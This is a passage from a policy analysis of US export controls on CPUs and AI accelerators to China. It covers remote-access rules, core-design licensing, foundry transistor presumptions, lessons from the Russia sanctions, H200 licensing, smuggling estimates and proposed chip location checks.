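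Huawei then kept selling laptops by switching to its own processor. In May 2025 it introduced laptops with the Kirin X90, which uses the Arm instruction set, and with its own operating system in place of Windows. The analysis firm TechInsights found that the Chinese foundry SMIC had made the chip with a seven-nanometre process, a generation that TSMC had begun producing in volume in 2018. Huawei's servers depended less on Intel because the company had introduced its own Kunpeng server CPUs in 2019.

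A control on buyers works only if the seller knows who the buyer is. Identifying the buyer is harder with CPUs than with large AI servers because distributors resell so many CPUs. The China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops nuclear weapons, has been on the Entity List since 1997. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2023 that the academy had obtained chips from Intel and Nvidia at least a dozen times since 2020, many of them through resellers. A few dozen CPUs are easy to buy this way, but a cloud company that needs thousands every quarter, with warranties and technical support, would find it much harder to hide its purchases.

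### From supercomputers to rented data centres

In October 2022 BIS introduced an end-use control on supercomputers in China. An exporter needs a licence to supply chips or computers, including many ordinary ones, if it knows they are for a machine capable of at least 100 petaflops on 64-bit or 200 on 32-bit numbers. The machine must also fit into 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres), so the definition is meant for dense installations rather than computers scattered around a country.

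This rule can apply to CPUs with no matrix unit. The AMD EPYC 9655 in DeepSeek's test servers performs about 12.6 trillion 64-bit operations a second at the clock speed used earlier for its TPP. About 8,000 of them would reach the 100-petaflop limit, as would about 1,500 H100s. DeepSeek's wider sandbox cluster, with a few thousand such CPUs, would probably stay below it. It is also unclear whether BIS would treat servers running thousands of unrelated sandboxes as a single machine.

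For years, these controls did not cover computing power that Chinese companies rented abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to a January 2009 opinion in which BIS held that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its regulations. BIS repeated this position in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent a Chinese company chips that Nvidia could not ship to that company.

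The rule of 19 November 2026 narrows the gap for AI chips. Its limit of 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, applies to the total that a data centre provides to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. At that rate, 760 H100s could still train a similar model in about five months.

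BIS also tried to block some ways round the limit. According to Morrison Foerster, the total includes linked data centres, which share work and data over a network as if they were one site. The control also applies if a data centre changes its customers after the chips arrive. It covers foreign products even if American parts make up only a small share of their value, though US rules often exempt such products. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. BIS will review applications case by case rather than refusing them all.

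A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. The limit hinders training more than inference. Separate sites would be almost as useful as one large site for answering users' questions, because each can run its own copy of a model. They would be much less useful for training one large model, because the chips would have to exchange results over long distances.

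The rule uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in a footnote that an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, replaced the old term with the new one. The rule still applies to chips under 3A090, except high-bandwidth memory sold separately, and to computers under 4A090. The new term does not limit it to more powerful systems.

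Whether CPUs count towards a data centre's total therefore depends on how they are classified. About 1,790 Xeon 6980Ps would reach 12 million TPP if BIS classified them by their all-core boost speed. If Intel fused off their matrix units, they would fall outside 3A090 and add nothing to the total. The EPYC 9655 also falls outside 3A090 and adds nothing, and the same is probably true of Arm's AGI CPU and Nvidia's Vera.

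A Chinese developer can therefore rent CPUs abroad for its agents' sandboxes without coming near the limit. It could keep its accelerators in China and send the agents' programs to a data centre in Singapore to run. That would add perhaps a tenth of a second to each step, which matters little when the model takes several seconds to write its next instruction. Even a complete ban on selling CPUs to China would not prevent this unless BIS also extended the remote-access rule to cover CPUs.

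An operator that relies on the exemption for commercial recommender systems has to keep monitoring its customers' work, because an accelerator used to rank videos can later be used to train a language model. Agents would make this monitoring harder, because much of their CPU work consists of compiling programs, opening web pages and querying databases, and ordinary software companies rent CPUs for the same tasks. An operator might recognise an agent by the large number of short-lived sandboxes it uses, but companies that test their software automatically show the same pattern.

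### Licences for core designs

To design a CPU, a company needs an instruction set, which is the list of commands that software can give the processor, and cores, which are the circuits that carry out those commands. It can design its own cores or license finished designs. CSET points out that most AI chips have a custom instruction set, whereas almost all CPUs rely on technology from Intel, AMD, Arm or a supplier of RISC-V designs. An AI chip can use a custom instruction set because it runs a limited range of programs that its maker can adapt, but a CPU is of little use unless it can run the millions of programs that already exist.

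CPU designers thus depend on a small number of suppliers, and the United States has used this dependence to restrict them. In 2016 AMD licensed the design of its first Zen cores to a joint venture with the Chinese company Hygon, which then sold server CPUs compatible with AMD's and Intel's. BIS put Hygon on the Entity List in June 2019, and AMD said it would not transfer any newer designs. But Hygon kept the design and knowledge it already had, and it has continued to develop and sell server CPUs.

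An older entry on the control list, 3E002, covers the technology needed to develop or produce certain processor cores, regardless of the recipient. One criterion is whether a core is designed to produce more than four 64-bit floating-point results per clock cycle. The United States agreed this list with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, so Britain, where the chip designer Arm is based, controls the same technology.

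In December 2022 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba could not obtain Arm's Neoverse V cores, the fastest Arm had designed for servers, because Arm had concluded that neither the American nor the British government would approve the licence. Alibaba had reportedly used a slower design, the Neoverse N2, in its Yitian 710 server CPU of 2021. The N2 is within the limit in 3E002, and the first V core exceeds it. The N2 has two 128-bit vector units that can each produce two 64-bit results at a time, so the core produces four per cycle, which is just within the limit. The first V core has two 256-bit units and produces eight.

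The entry covers knowledge of how to make a core but not the finished chip. Arm's AGI CPU, which Lenovo and ByteDance plan to use in China, reportedly contains a later core from the family that Alibaba could not license. Controlling the design but not the chip has some logic, because a company with the design can produce its own chips for years and learn from it, while a company that buys chips has to come back for more, and the seller or its government can refuse. But if the aim is to limit how many programs Chinese agents can run this year, finished chips matter more, because a design takes years to turn into a chip.

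Jurisdiction can also be a problem. When Huawei went on the Entity List in 2019, Arm at first suspended its dealings with the company. A few months later, Arm decided that the instruction sets Huawei needed were of British origin and that it could keep licensing them. American rules on core designs are therefore much stronger when Britain applies the same rules.

RISC-V avoids most of these licences. It is an open instruction set that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began developing in 2010, and anyone may design a processor for it without paying or asking permission. The specification is public, and US export rules generally do not apply to published technology. The organisation that maintains RISC-V moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020, after members worried about US trade restrictions.

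In 2023 several members of Congress wanted the Commerce Department to require a licence before Americans could work with Chinese organisations on RISC-V. The department does not appear to have adopted such a rule. It could restrict American companies' collaboration on RISC-V or their sales of finished cores, but it could not withdraw a specification that engineers around the world have already downloaded.

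Still, making a CPU takes more than an instruction set. Designing a fast core takes a large team several years, though the existing designs they can build on keep improving. The Chinese Academy of Sciences publishes the designs of its XiangShan cores, and Alibaba announced a RISC-V core for servers, the XuanTie C930, in 2025. Companies that switch to a new instruction set also have to rebuild their software, which for DeepSeek would mean rebuilding thousands of sandbox environments. Making a server CPU that can compete with Intel's also requires a foundry with an advanced process.

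### Foundries and the presumption about advanced chips

A foundry receives a chip design as a file of geometric shapes. It can measure the chip's area and estimate the number of transistors, but it cannot easily tell from the file how fast the chip will multiply matrices or where the customer will sell it. In 2024, for example, dies that TSMC had made for another customer turned up in Huawei's AI accelerators.

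Before then, BIS had told foundries to look for two warning signs together, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more than 50 billion transistors. CSET objected that this would miss most CPUs, because very few use HBM. Alibaba's Yitian 710, for example, has about 60 billion transistors but uses ordinary memory, so it had only one of the two signs. If a designer had added large matrix units to such a chip, a foundry following the guidance would have had no particular reason to look closer.

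In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security reversed the burden of proof. Foundries now had to presume that any logic chip made with a process of 16 nanometres or below was a 3A090.a chip for data centres, unless they had grounds to treat it otherwise. A general-purpose chip could escape the presumption in several ways:

- Its designer could be on a list of approved companies, or have authorised status, in which case the foundry could generally rely on the designer's own classification.
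- The foundry could package the chip outside China and confirm that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company, which mounts the silicon and connects it to the outside, could confirm the transistor count instead.

Under the rule, the limit would also rise to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029 for chips without HBM that went through an approved packaging company. BIS thus expected ordinary chips to eventually reach the limit, as ordinary computers had under MTOPS.

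A transistor count is easy to check but a crude way to tell processors apart. Xiaomi's XRING O1, a 2025 phone processor, has 19 billion transistors and is under the limit. The Yitian 710 has twice the permitted number and fails, although its TPP is only about 210 to 420 by the method used for Arm's AGI CPU. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, a third more than the Yitian 710, and at least 37 times its TPP. Server CPUs use most of their transistors for caches and control circuits, which add nothing to TPP. Dropping the HBM condition solved the problem that CSET had identified, but the rule therefore treats large CPUs as AI chips until somebody proves otherwise.

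The rule of November 2026 removed most of these exits for designers in China and some for designers in other countries that need a licence for AI chips. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed people, describes the effect. TSMC used to check the computing power of certain Chinese designs to decide whether the controls covered them. It can no longer clear affected customers this way, and it is halting their orders at 16 nanometres and below unless they obtain a US licence. These customers can generally still use the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, as long as their chips have no HBM and need no advanced packaging. The list of approved designers includes AMD, Apple and Nvidia but no company from mainland China.

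The stop affects much more than AI chips. In *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, Morales (2026) mentions chips for phones, televisions and cars, and notes that the 16- and 14-nanometre processes are a decade old. In *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China*, Faisal (2026) summarises other press reports that Xiaomi and many Chinese designers of car chips are among those affected. People in the industry expect the US government to approve licences for phone chips eventually, but with delays. If it does, the measure will work more as a requirement for US review of each of these chips than as a ban on them.

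The United States has restricted general-purpose processors on a large scale without mentioning CPUs. The restrictions depend largely on where a chip's designer or the designer's parent company is based, so two similar CPUs from the same foundry can face different rules. Alibaba now probably needs a licence to have TSMC make a successor to the Yitian 710 on an advanced process, even if the chip has no matrix unit. But AMD can have TSMC make a 96-core EPYC, which does more arithmetic, and sell it to Alibaba without a licence under 3A090.

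Chinese designers can turn to SMIC to make their CPUs, as Huawei did for its laptops. But SMIC's advanced production lines also make Chinese AI accelerators, so every wafer used for CPUs leaves one fewer for accelerators. Chinese cloud companies therefore have a reason to keep buying American CPUs and leave the domestic lines to accelerators. As long as they do, a later American restriction on those CPUs would hurt them more, because they would have fewer alternatives ready.

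## A ban on almost every processor: Russia since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies restricted exports of almost every processor to Russia. Chip executives say a control on AI CPUs would require limiting every processor. The governments were targeting Russia's weapons industry, so they didn't need to separate AI chips from other processors. The result shows how well governments can enforce a ban that doesn't depend on a definition of an AI chip.

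### What the ban covers

In February 2022 BIS began to require a licence for sending Russia anything in several categories of the control list, including electronics and computers, and its general policy was to refuse applications. The requirement covered even the slower chips in 3A991, and a special foreign direct product rule extended it to many chips made abroad. The European Union banned sales of a similar range of electronics the same week.

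Taiwan issued a list of 57 export-controlled items for Russia on 6 April 2022, according to Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan issues list of Russia related export controls*. The controls allow only CPUs that run below 25 megahertz, a speed Intel passed in 1989. The limits exclude even many microcontrollers, the small processors inside household appliances, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan Restricts Russia, Belarus to CPUs Under 25 MHz Frequency*. A microcontroller that costs about a dollar today runs at 133 megahertz.

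The fuller wording in The FPS Review's *Taiwan Export Ban Restricts Russia and Belarus to CPUs* adds a second test, which covers processors that perform at least five billion floating-point operations a second and have an arithmetic unit that handles 32 bits or more. The same numbers appear in 3A991 and in the EU's list for Russia. A processor that meets either test is on Taiwan's list and needs an export licence, but it is not automatically banned. However, Taiwan's economics ministry said in January 2023 that it would review applications strictly, WorldECR (2023) reported, so in practice the limits work much like a ban.

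The United States also restricts goods by customs code, the number that exporters everywhere use to declare what they ship. In one 2024 rule, BIS added 522 codes to its licence requirement for Russia and Belarus. A customs officer can apply a code without knowing a chip's clock speed or its TPP.

BIS also drew up the Common High Priority List with the EU, Japan and Britain. It contains 50 customs codes for goods that Russia seeks for its weapons. The first tier covers integrated circuits, and one of its codes, 854231, includes processors and controllers, from the one-dollar microcontroller to a $10,000 server CPU. The list serves as a warning to exporters about which goods middlemen are likely to divert to Russia, but it imposes no controls of its own, as BakerHostetler's *Current State of U.S. Export Controls* (2023) explains.

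A broad ban can be easier to enforce than a narrow one. Simola (2026) points out in *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* that 40% of the EU's pre-war trade with Russia is still legal, so an exporter can declare a banned product under a permitted code. This would not work if every code were banned.

### How many chips still arrive

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so researchers add up what other countries report selling to it. The KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, does this for the 50 high-priority codes. Its *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) uses reports from countries that account for 97% to 98% of Russia's imports. Imports of these goods fell to well under half their pre-invasion average within months, then partly recovered from late 2022 as Chinese sales grew. China's share rose from 25–30%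 before the war to about 75%.

Russian buyers had also stockpiled chips. Chip imports from the Netherlands, their main source, jumped from about $20 million a month in 2021 to $63 million that December. BIS feared similar stockpiling in China.

Risinger and colleagues warned that their method undercounts, because sellers have reasons to hide trade with Russia. KSE Institute's *Official trade statistics may not fully reflect the true volume* (October 2026) compared the export reports with records of individual import transactions and found a large undercount. For Hong Kong, the records suggested that trade in chips and other electronic components was three to four times the reported amount. Russia's total imports of high-priority goods may have matched or exceeded pre-war levels in 2023 before declining in 2024. Microelectronics was the only tier of these goods that stayed consistently above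 its pre-war level.

The new estimate makes the ban look much less effective against processors than the tracker's earlier editions did. Simola's comparison of 2021 with 2024, however, shows that Russia's trade in processors and controllers fell, even in Russian import data. But Risinger and colleagues consider such data incomplete after 2023, so the KSE Institute's later estimate, which combines two kinds of record, seems more reliable.

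Across all banned goods, the effect is clearer. *Trade sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) uses Russian customs data to compare banned products with others before and after the invasion. Direct imports of the banned goods fell by more than half. Resale through third countries offset part of the drop, but total imports of these goods were still down 27% through 2023. Russian companies that had relied on them lost 14% of their output. Microelectronics imports held up much better than the average, perhaps because a chip that thousands of distributors keep in stock is easier to replace or resell than a bulky machine from a single German manufacturer.

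Pre-war imports are also a poor baseline, because a country at war needs more chips for weapons. Russia would probably have bought even more without the ban, but nobody knows how much more.

Many of the goods still come from Western companies. *Sanctions Circumvention* (Shkurenko, 2026) divides Russia's high-priority imports by where the maker is based and where it produced them. The "coalition" consists of the countries that impose the controls.

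| Source of the goods | 2023 | Estimate published in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies outside the coalition | 55% | 67% |
| Factories in coalition countries, through middlemen elsewhere | 21% | 16% |
| Coalition companies' factories in other countries | 18% | 13% |

Coalition companies' share fell from about 39% to 29%. Their share of the foreign components found in Russian weapons is far higher. About 68% of the roughly 5,800 that Ukraine has identified came from American companies, led by Analog Devices and Texas Instruments. Those two sell mostly signal-processing and control chips rather than server CPUs, and some of the parts may date from before the ban.

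Pressure on middlemen has worked better than the original bans. EU export bans on military goods raised the cost of the trade by only 19%, according to *The Effectiveness of EU Export Bans on Military Goods* (Scheckenhofer, Teti and colleagues, 2026). After governments tightened enforcement and pressed intermediary countries in early 2024, exports fell to 8% of their pre-war level. India's monthly sales to Russia of one tier of electronics reached $137 million in August 2024, then dropped to $7 million in September, after the US Treasury had reportedly warned Indian banks about such business. The threat of losing access to the dollar can make banks refuse this business even if they have no interest in export law.

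### What Russia pays

*From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025) found that Russia pays more for banned goods even when it buys them from countries that have not joined the sanctions. The Moscow Times reported the paper's figures in *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025). Between 2021 and 2024, the prices China charged Russia for controlled goods rose by 87% on average, compared with 9% for similar goods sold to other customers. Russia spent 76% more on Chinese ball bearings but received 13% fewer, so the price per bearing roughly doubled.

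Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in the tracker's second edition, report a much higher figure, with Russia paying China about 300% more than China's other customers did in 2025. But the premium across all of Russia's suppliers, measured against world prices, was below 50% for most of the war. Both figures depend heavily on method, and Russia already paid China more before the invasion. Customs codes also mix cheap and expensive products, so the average price of a "processor" rises if Russia buys better ones.

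The price increase was probably smaller for chips, since Risinger and Hilgenstock found that China's premiums were lowest in the two tiers that cover integrated circuits and wireless components. But the increase still complicates the KSE Institute's finding about microelectronics, which appears to rest on dollar values. If chip prices had risen by the full 87%, Russia would have had to spend 87% more than before the war to buy the same number of chips.

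Prices rose because sellers charged Russia more when it had few alternatives, not because Russia switched to more expensive countries. Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) found in *Working Around Sanctions* that the countries Russia turned to were on the whole cheaper than its old sources, and that they fully made up for the loss of two thirds of strategic products. Simola adds that the replacements are often of lower quality.

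Higher chip prices matter less for weapons than for most products. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and contains $5,000 worth of chips. If the chips quadruple in price, the missile costs $15,000, or 1.5%, more. Simola concludes that the costs of sanctions as a whole have not been large enough to halt the war.

### Baikal and Elbrus

Before the invasion, Russia had two well-known families of CPUs. Baikal Electronics designed Baikal chips around Arm cores, and MCST designed Elbrus chips with its own instruction set. TSMC manufactured the current models of both and stopped supplying Russia soon after the invasion. In May 2022 Britain sanctioned the two companies. The sanctions also cut Baikal off from new licences for Arm's designs.

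MCST turned to Mikron, a foundry near Moscow whose most advanced established process was 90 nanometres, a generation that leading manufacturers had introduced around 2004. An Elbrus that Mikron had made earlier had two cores running at 300 megahertz, while the Elbrus-8C, made by TSMC, had eight at 1.3 gigahertz. Multiplying cores by clock speed puts the TSMC chip about 17 times ahead, before counting any improvement in the cores themselves.

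Baikal had trouble even with packaging its chips, which is much easier than making the silicon. The newspaper Vedomosti reported in 2024 that more than half of the Baikal processors that Russian plants had packaged were defective.

Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, tested Elbrus servers in 2021, before the ban, when TSMC was still making the processors, and found them too slow and short of memory. Russia's chip industry now gets 84% of its materials from domestic producers, but those producers still rely on foreign raw materials to make nearly all of them, according to CNews' *Российская микроэлектроника на 84% перешла на отечественные материалы* (2026). BlackSeaNews' *РФ провалила імпортозаміщення у «Кинжалах» і повернулася до американських процесорів* reports that Ukraine's commissioner for sanctions policy, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, said in September 2026 that Russia had gone back to American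 chips in its Kinzhal missile because its own substitutes performed poorly. His claim comes from one side in the war, though it fits the history of Baikal and Elbrus.

The ban therefore hurt Russia's own CPU designs far more than its supply of foreign chips. A foundry makes each design for a single customer it knows, so production stops if the foundry refuses. A finished Intel or AMD processor, however, can change hands several times before it reaches Russia.

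### From Russia to China

China would be much better placed than Russia to make its own CPUs. *SMIC narrows Intel's metal pitch gap* (Li and Yang, 2026) reports that Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor is made on the third generation of SMIC's seven-nanometre-class process. Losing foreign foundries would set Chinese designers back, but not nearly as far as 90 nanometres.

A similar ban on China would also cost exporters far more than the ban on Russia did. Russia bought an almost negligible share of the coalition's high-priority goods before the war. South Korea alone sold $27.2 billion of information and communications technology to mainland China and Hong Kong in October 2026, 39% of its exports in that category, according to Global Times' *South Korea's ICT exports to Chinese mainland, HK jump 213.1% in Oct* (2026). That is more than a thousand times the value of the chips the Netherlands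 sold Russia in an average month of 2021. Not all of this trade is in processors, but a ban as broad as the one on Russia would cover much of it. Governments might well refuse to give up their largest market to slow AI development, even though they gave up a small one to punish an invasion.

China also exports chips. It exported $177 billion of integrated circuits in the first half of 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 1H26 IC exports jump 96% on AI hardware demand* (2026), some of them from foreign-owned plants. Factories in China also put American processors into laptops and other devices for the rest of the world. A total ban would stop these factories unless it exempted them and somebody checked that each processor left the country again. If the factories installed 100 million processors a year for export and one in a thousand went missing, that would be 100,000 chips a year. Most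 would be laptop chips, which are poor substitutes for server CPUs, but DeepSeek's whole sandbox cluster needs only a few thousand server CPUs.

A ban on China would be easier to enforce in one respect, because China has no neighbour of its own size to buy through. Russia's biggest alternative supplier and its most important middlemen are in mainland China and Hong Kong, which import so many chips for local use that nobody can pick out Russia's share in the totals. If China bought tens of thousands of server CPUs through another country, the extra orders would stand out in most countries' trade figures.

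AI developers also buy differently from weapons makers, who need modest numbers of many cheap parts. A data centre needs large numbers of matching components, and Russia does seem to be short of these. *Russia considers reinstating parallel imports of Samsung, SK Hynix products* (Chen, 2026) reports that Russia is considering whether to allow imports of the two companies' products without their consent again, to relieve a shortage of memory and storage in its data centres. Memory is scarce worldwide, however, so export controls are only part of the cause.

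The higher prices that Russia pays would barely slow a Chinese developer that uses CPUs for agents. Amazon's sandboxes cost at most 4% as much as the accelerators they served. If CPUs cost 87% more, this would add at most about 3.5% of the accelerator bill, and at four times the price it would add about 12%. A company that runs models entirely on CPUs would be affected much more, since processors are a large part of its costs. To slow agent developers much, a ban would have to cause a shortage of CPUs, but the latest estimates suggest that the ban on Russia has not kept the value of its chip imports below the pre-war level.

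## The record of AI chip controls on China since 2022

AI accelerators are easier to control than CPUs. Nvidia designs most of them, each one costs tens of thousands of dollars, and a few large companies account for most Chinese purchases. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. The results of those restrictions are probably an upper limit on what the same kind of control could achieve for CPUs.

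### Chips made to fit the rules

Nvidia responded to the first rule within weeks by announcing the A800 in November 2022, and it announced the H800 a few months later. Both had slower chip-to-chip links but full computing speed. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, $4 billion of it for delivery in 2024. BIS restricted both chips in October 2023, so Chinese companies had about a year to buy accelerators nearly as good as any on the market.

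DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about two months on 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia could legally sell to China for most of 2023. V3 is therefore better evidence of how much the first rule allowed than of export controls failing, though many people took V3, and the R1 model that DeepSeek built on it, as proof that the controls had failed.

Nvidia's H20 chip complied with the October 2023 rule, and analysts expected the company to sell more than a million of them in 2024. The H20 had fast memory but limited computing power, so the rule reduced Chinese companies' access to chips for training AI models far more than their access to chips for answering users' queries.

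When the US government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. In July the Trump administration said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. By then Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia to ask whether the chip contained tracking or remote shut-off functions. After July the main obstacle to sales was the Chinese government, which discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold very few.

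In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire called this refusal "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. On 8 December 2025 the administration announced that it would allow sales of a better chip, the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. Beijing's response to the H200 fits McGuire's explanation much less well.

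### The H200's licences and deliveries

The January 2026 rule that opened case-by-case review for the H200 protects American customers' orders and sets other conditions on sales to China. The seller must certify that production for China will not divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users. The Chinese buyer must screen the chips' remote users. A laboratory with headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale must test the chips, though it may test only a sample from each batch. Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, the chips must first enter the United States, where the government charges a 25% tariff.

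The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), released with normally confidential records, gives the best figures on licences. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. The committee objected that some approvals were for Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies, and that Nvidia had proposed to work through possible smuggling fronts.

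EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that US tables dated 11 May 2026 mark the licensed transactions "Approved, not shipped". Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could each buy 75,000 Nvidia chips, and subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent could each buy another 75,000 from AMD. With similar approvals for the ride-hailing company DiDi and the video company Kuaishou, AMD had permission to sell at least 300,000 chips. If all of these were MI325Xs, the January rule's 50% limit would require AMD to ship 600,000 MI325Xs in the United States before it could deliver all 300,000 to China.

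On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Beijing had only just begun to let AI companies buy them. The companies had to state how many chips they wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites analysts who thought Beijing wanted to ease a temporary bottleneck in training and still aimed for self-sufficiency.

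In August, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in mainland China, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. Washington had cleared each company for up to 100,000, more than the May tables listed. To protect Chinese chipmakers, Chinese officials wanted the companies to keep the remaining chips outside the mainland, and said they could send them to Hong Kong.

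Hong Kong was an obvious choice because it satisfied both the US and Chinese governments. US export rules have treated it as part of China since 2020, so a sale there qualifies for case-by-case review, whereas a sale to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia would face a presumption of denial. Hong Kong is also a separate customs territory, so Beijing can treat chips there as not having entered the mainland.

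By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report with unnamed sources. Hong Kong could not use that many. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would need 420 megawatts, and *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*, in the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報財經新聞, mentions a lack of data centres and worries about electricity. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each on the mainland by early November.

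On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had no plans to resume. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts Nvidia's sales of these chips at $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, gave no reason for the halt. At an assumed $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, while the estimated 600,000 in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the Hong Kong stock as sold, or the estimate is too high.

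The companies' largest known order was for a weaker product, Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics card, which complies with the export limits. By October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered more than three million of the cards, at list prices totaling more than $35 billion. If each card had a TPP of only 1,600, the lowest that 3A090 can control, three million would have the arithmetic capacity of about 300,000 H100s. The buyers would need more networking and electricity than with H100s, as the earlier comparison of clusters showed, but they evidently consider the cards worth buying anyway.

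### Smuggled and rented chips

Researchers usually measure smuggling in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power as the smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000, close to the low end, and the higher figures in the range allow for undetected smuggling.

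Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that this known amount is about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself, which implies a legal and domestic total of about 1.2 million. Smuggled chips would then provide about a third of the computing power in China at the median, a fifth at the low end and more than half at the high end. The low and high estimates imply very different levels of success in enforcement, and the evidence does not settle which is right.

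The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) extrapolated from known cases to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggling supplied 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

Trade statistics provide separate evidence of chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. But countries also record trade differently for innocent reasons, such as when goods only pass through a port, so the gap suggests smuggling without establishing how much occurred.

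Prosecutors have caught only a fraction of this trade. The day the administration announced H200 sales, the Justice Department disclosed that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. That would be about 5,000 chips, less than 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others over a much larger alleged scheme, with sales of about $2.5 billion to a company in Southeast Asia. Such prosecutions can discourage established companies, which have more to lose than small traders.

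Enforcement also depends on what a government wants from Beijing at the time. When Kessler testified in July 2026, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese company to the Entity List since October, the longest pause in more than a decade. Reuters had reported that the department was holding back more than 100 additions, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions. Representative Bill Huizenga objected to guidance from 31 May, which he read as letting Chinese companies keep Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips they had obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler answered that companies without a licence should report the violation themselves.

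Prices on the unofficial market show that smugglers have not met demand. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than six million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. A server with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Worldwide demand for AI hardware also pushed prices up, and Beijing was partly responsible for the H200 shortage.

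Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, which was legal on any scale until BIS introduced its remote-access rule in November 2026. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Most of this came from chips from Chinese companies and cloud services abroad, with less from legal imports and smuggling. Days before the rule, Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent more capacity abroad because they feared tighter restrictions.

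### Location checks and the bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act would make exporters verify where advanced chips are after the sale. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a security mechanism in exported chips. The bill's text, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), lists several possible mechanisms, including periodic inspections of the buyer's site. Rehman, who has no legal background, argues that inspectors should arrive with little or no notice because periodic visits are easy to prepare for.

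The strictest mechanism would have the chip answer signals over the network. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an authenticated reply after four milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 400 kilometres of the server and cannot be in China. A slow reply proves little, since ordinary network delays could explain it, so a chip that fails the check still needs an inspection.

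The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about Foster's account.

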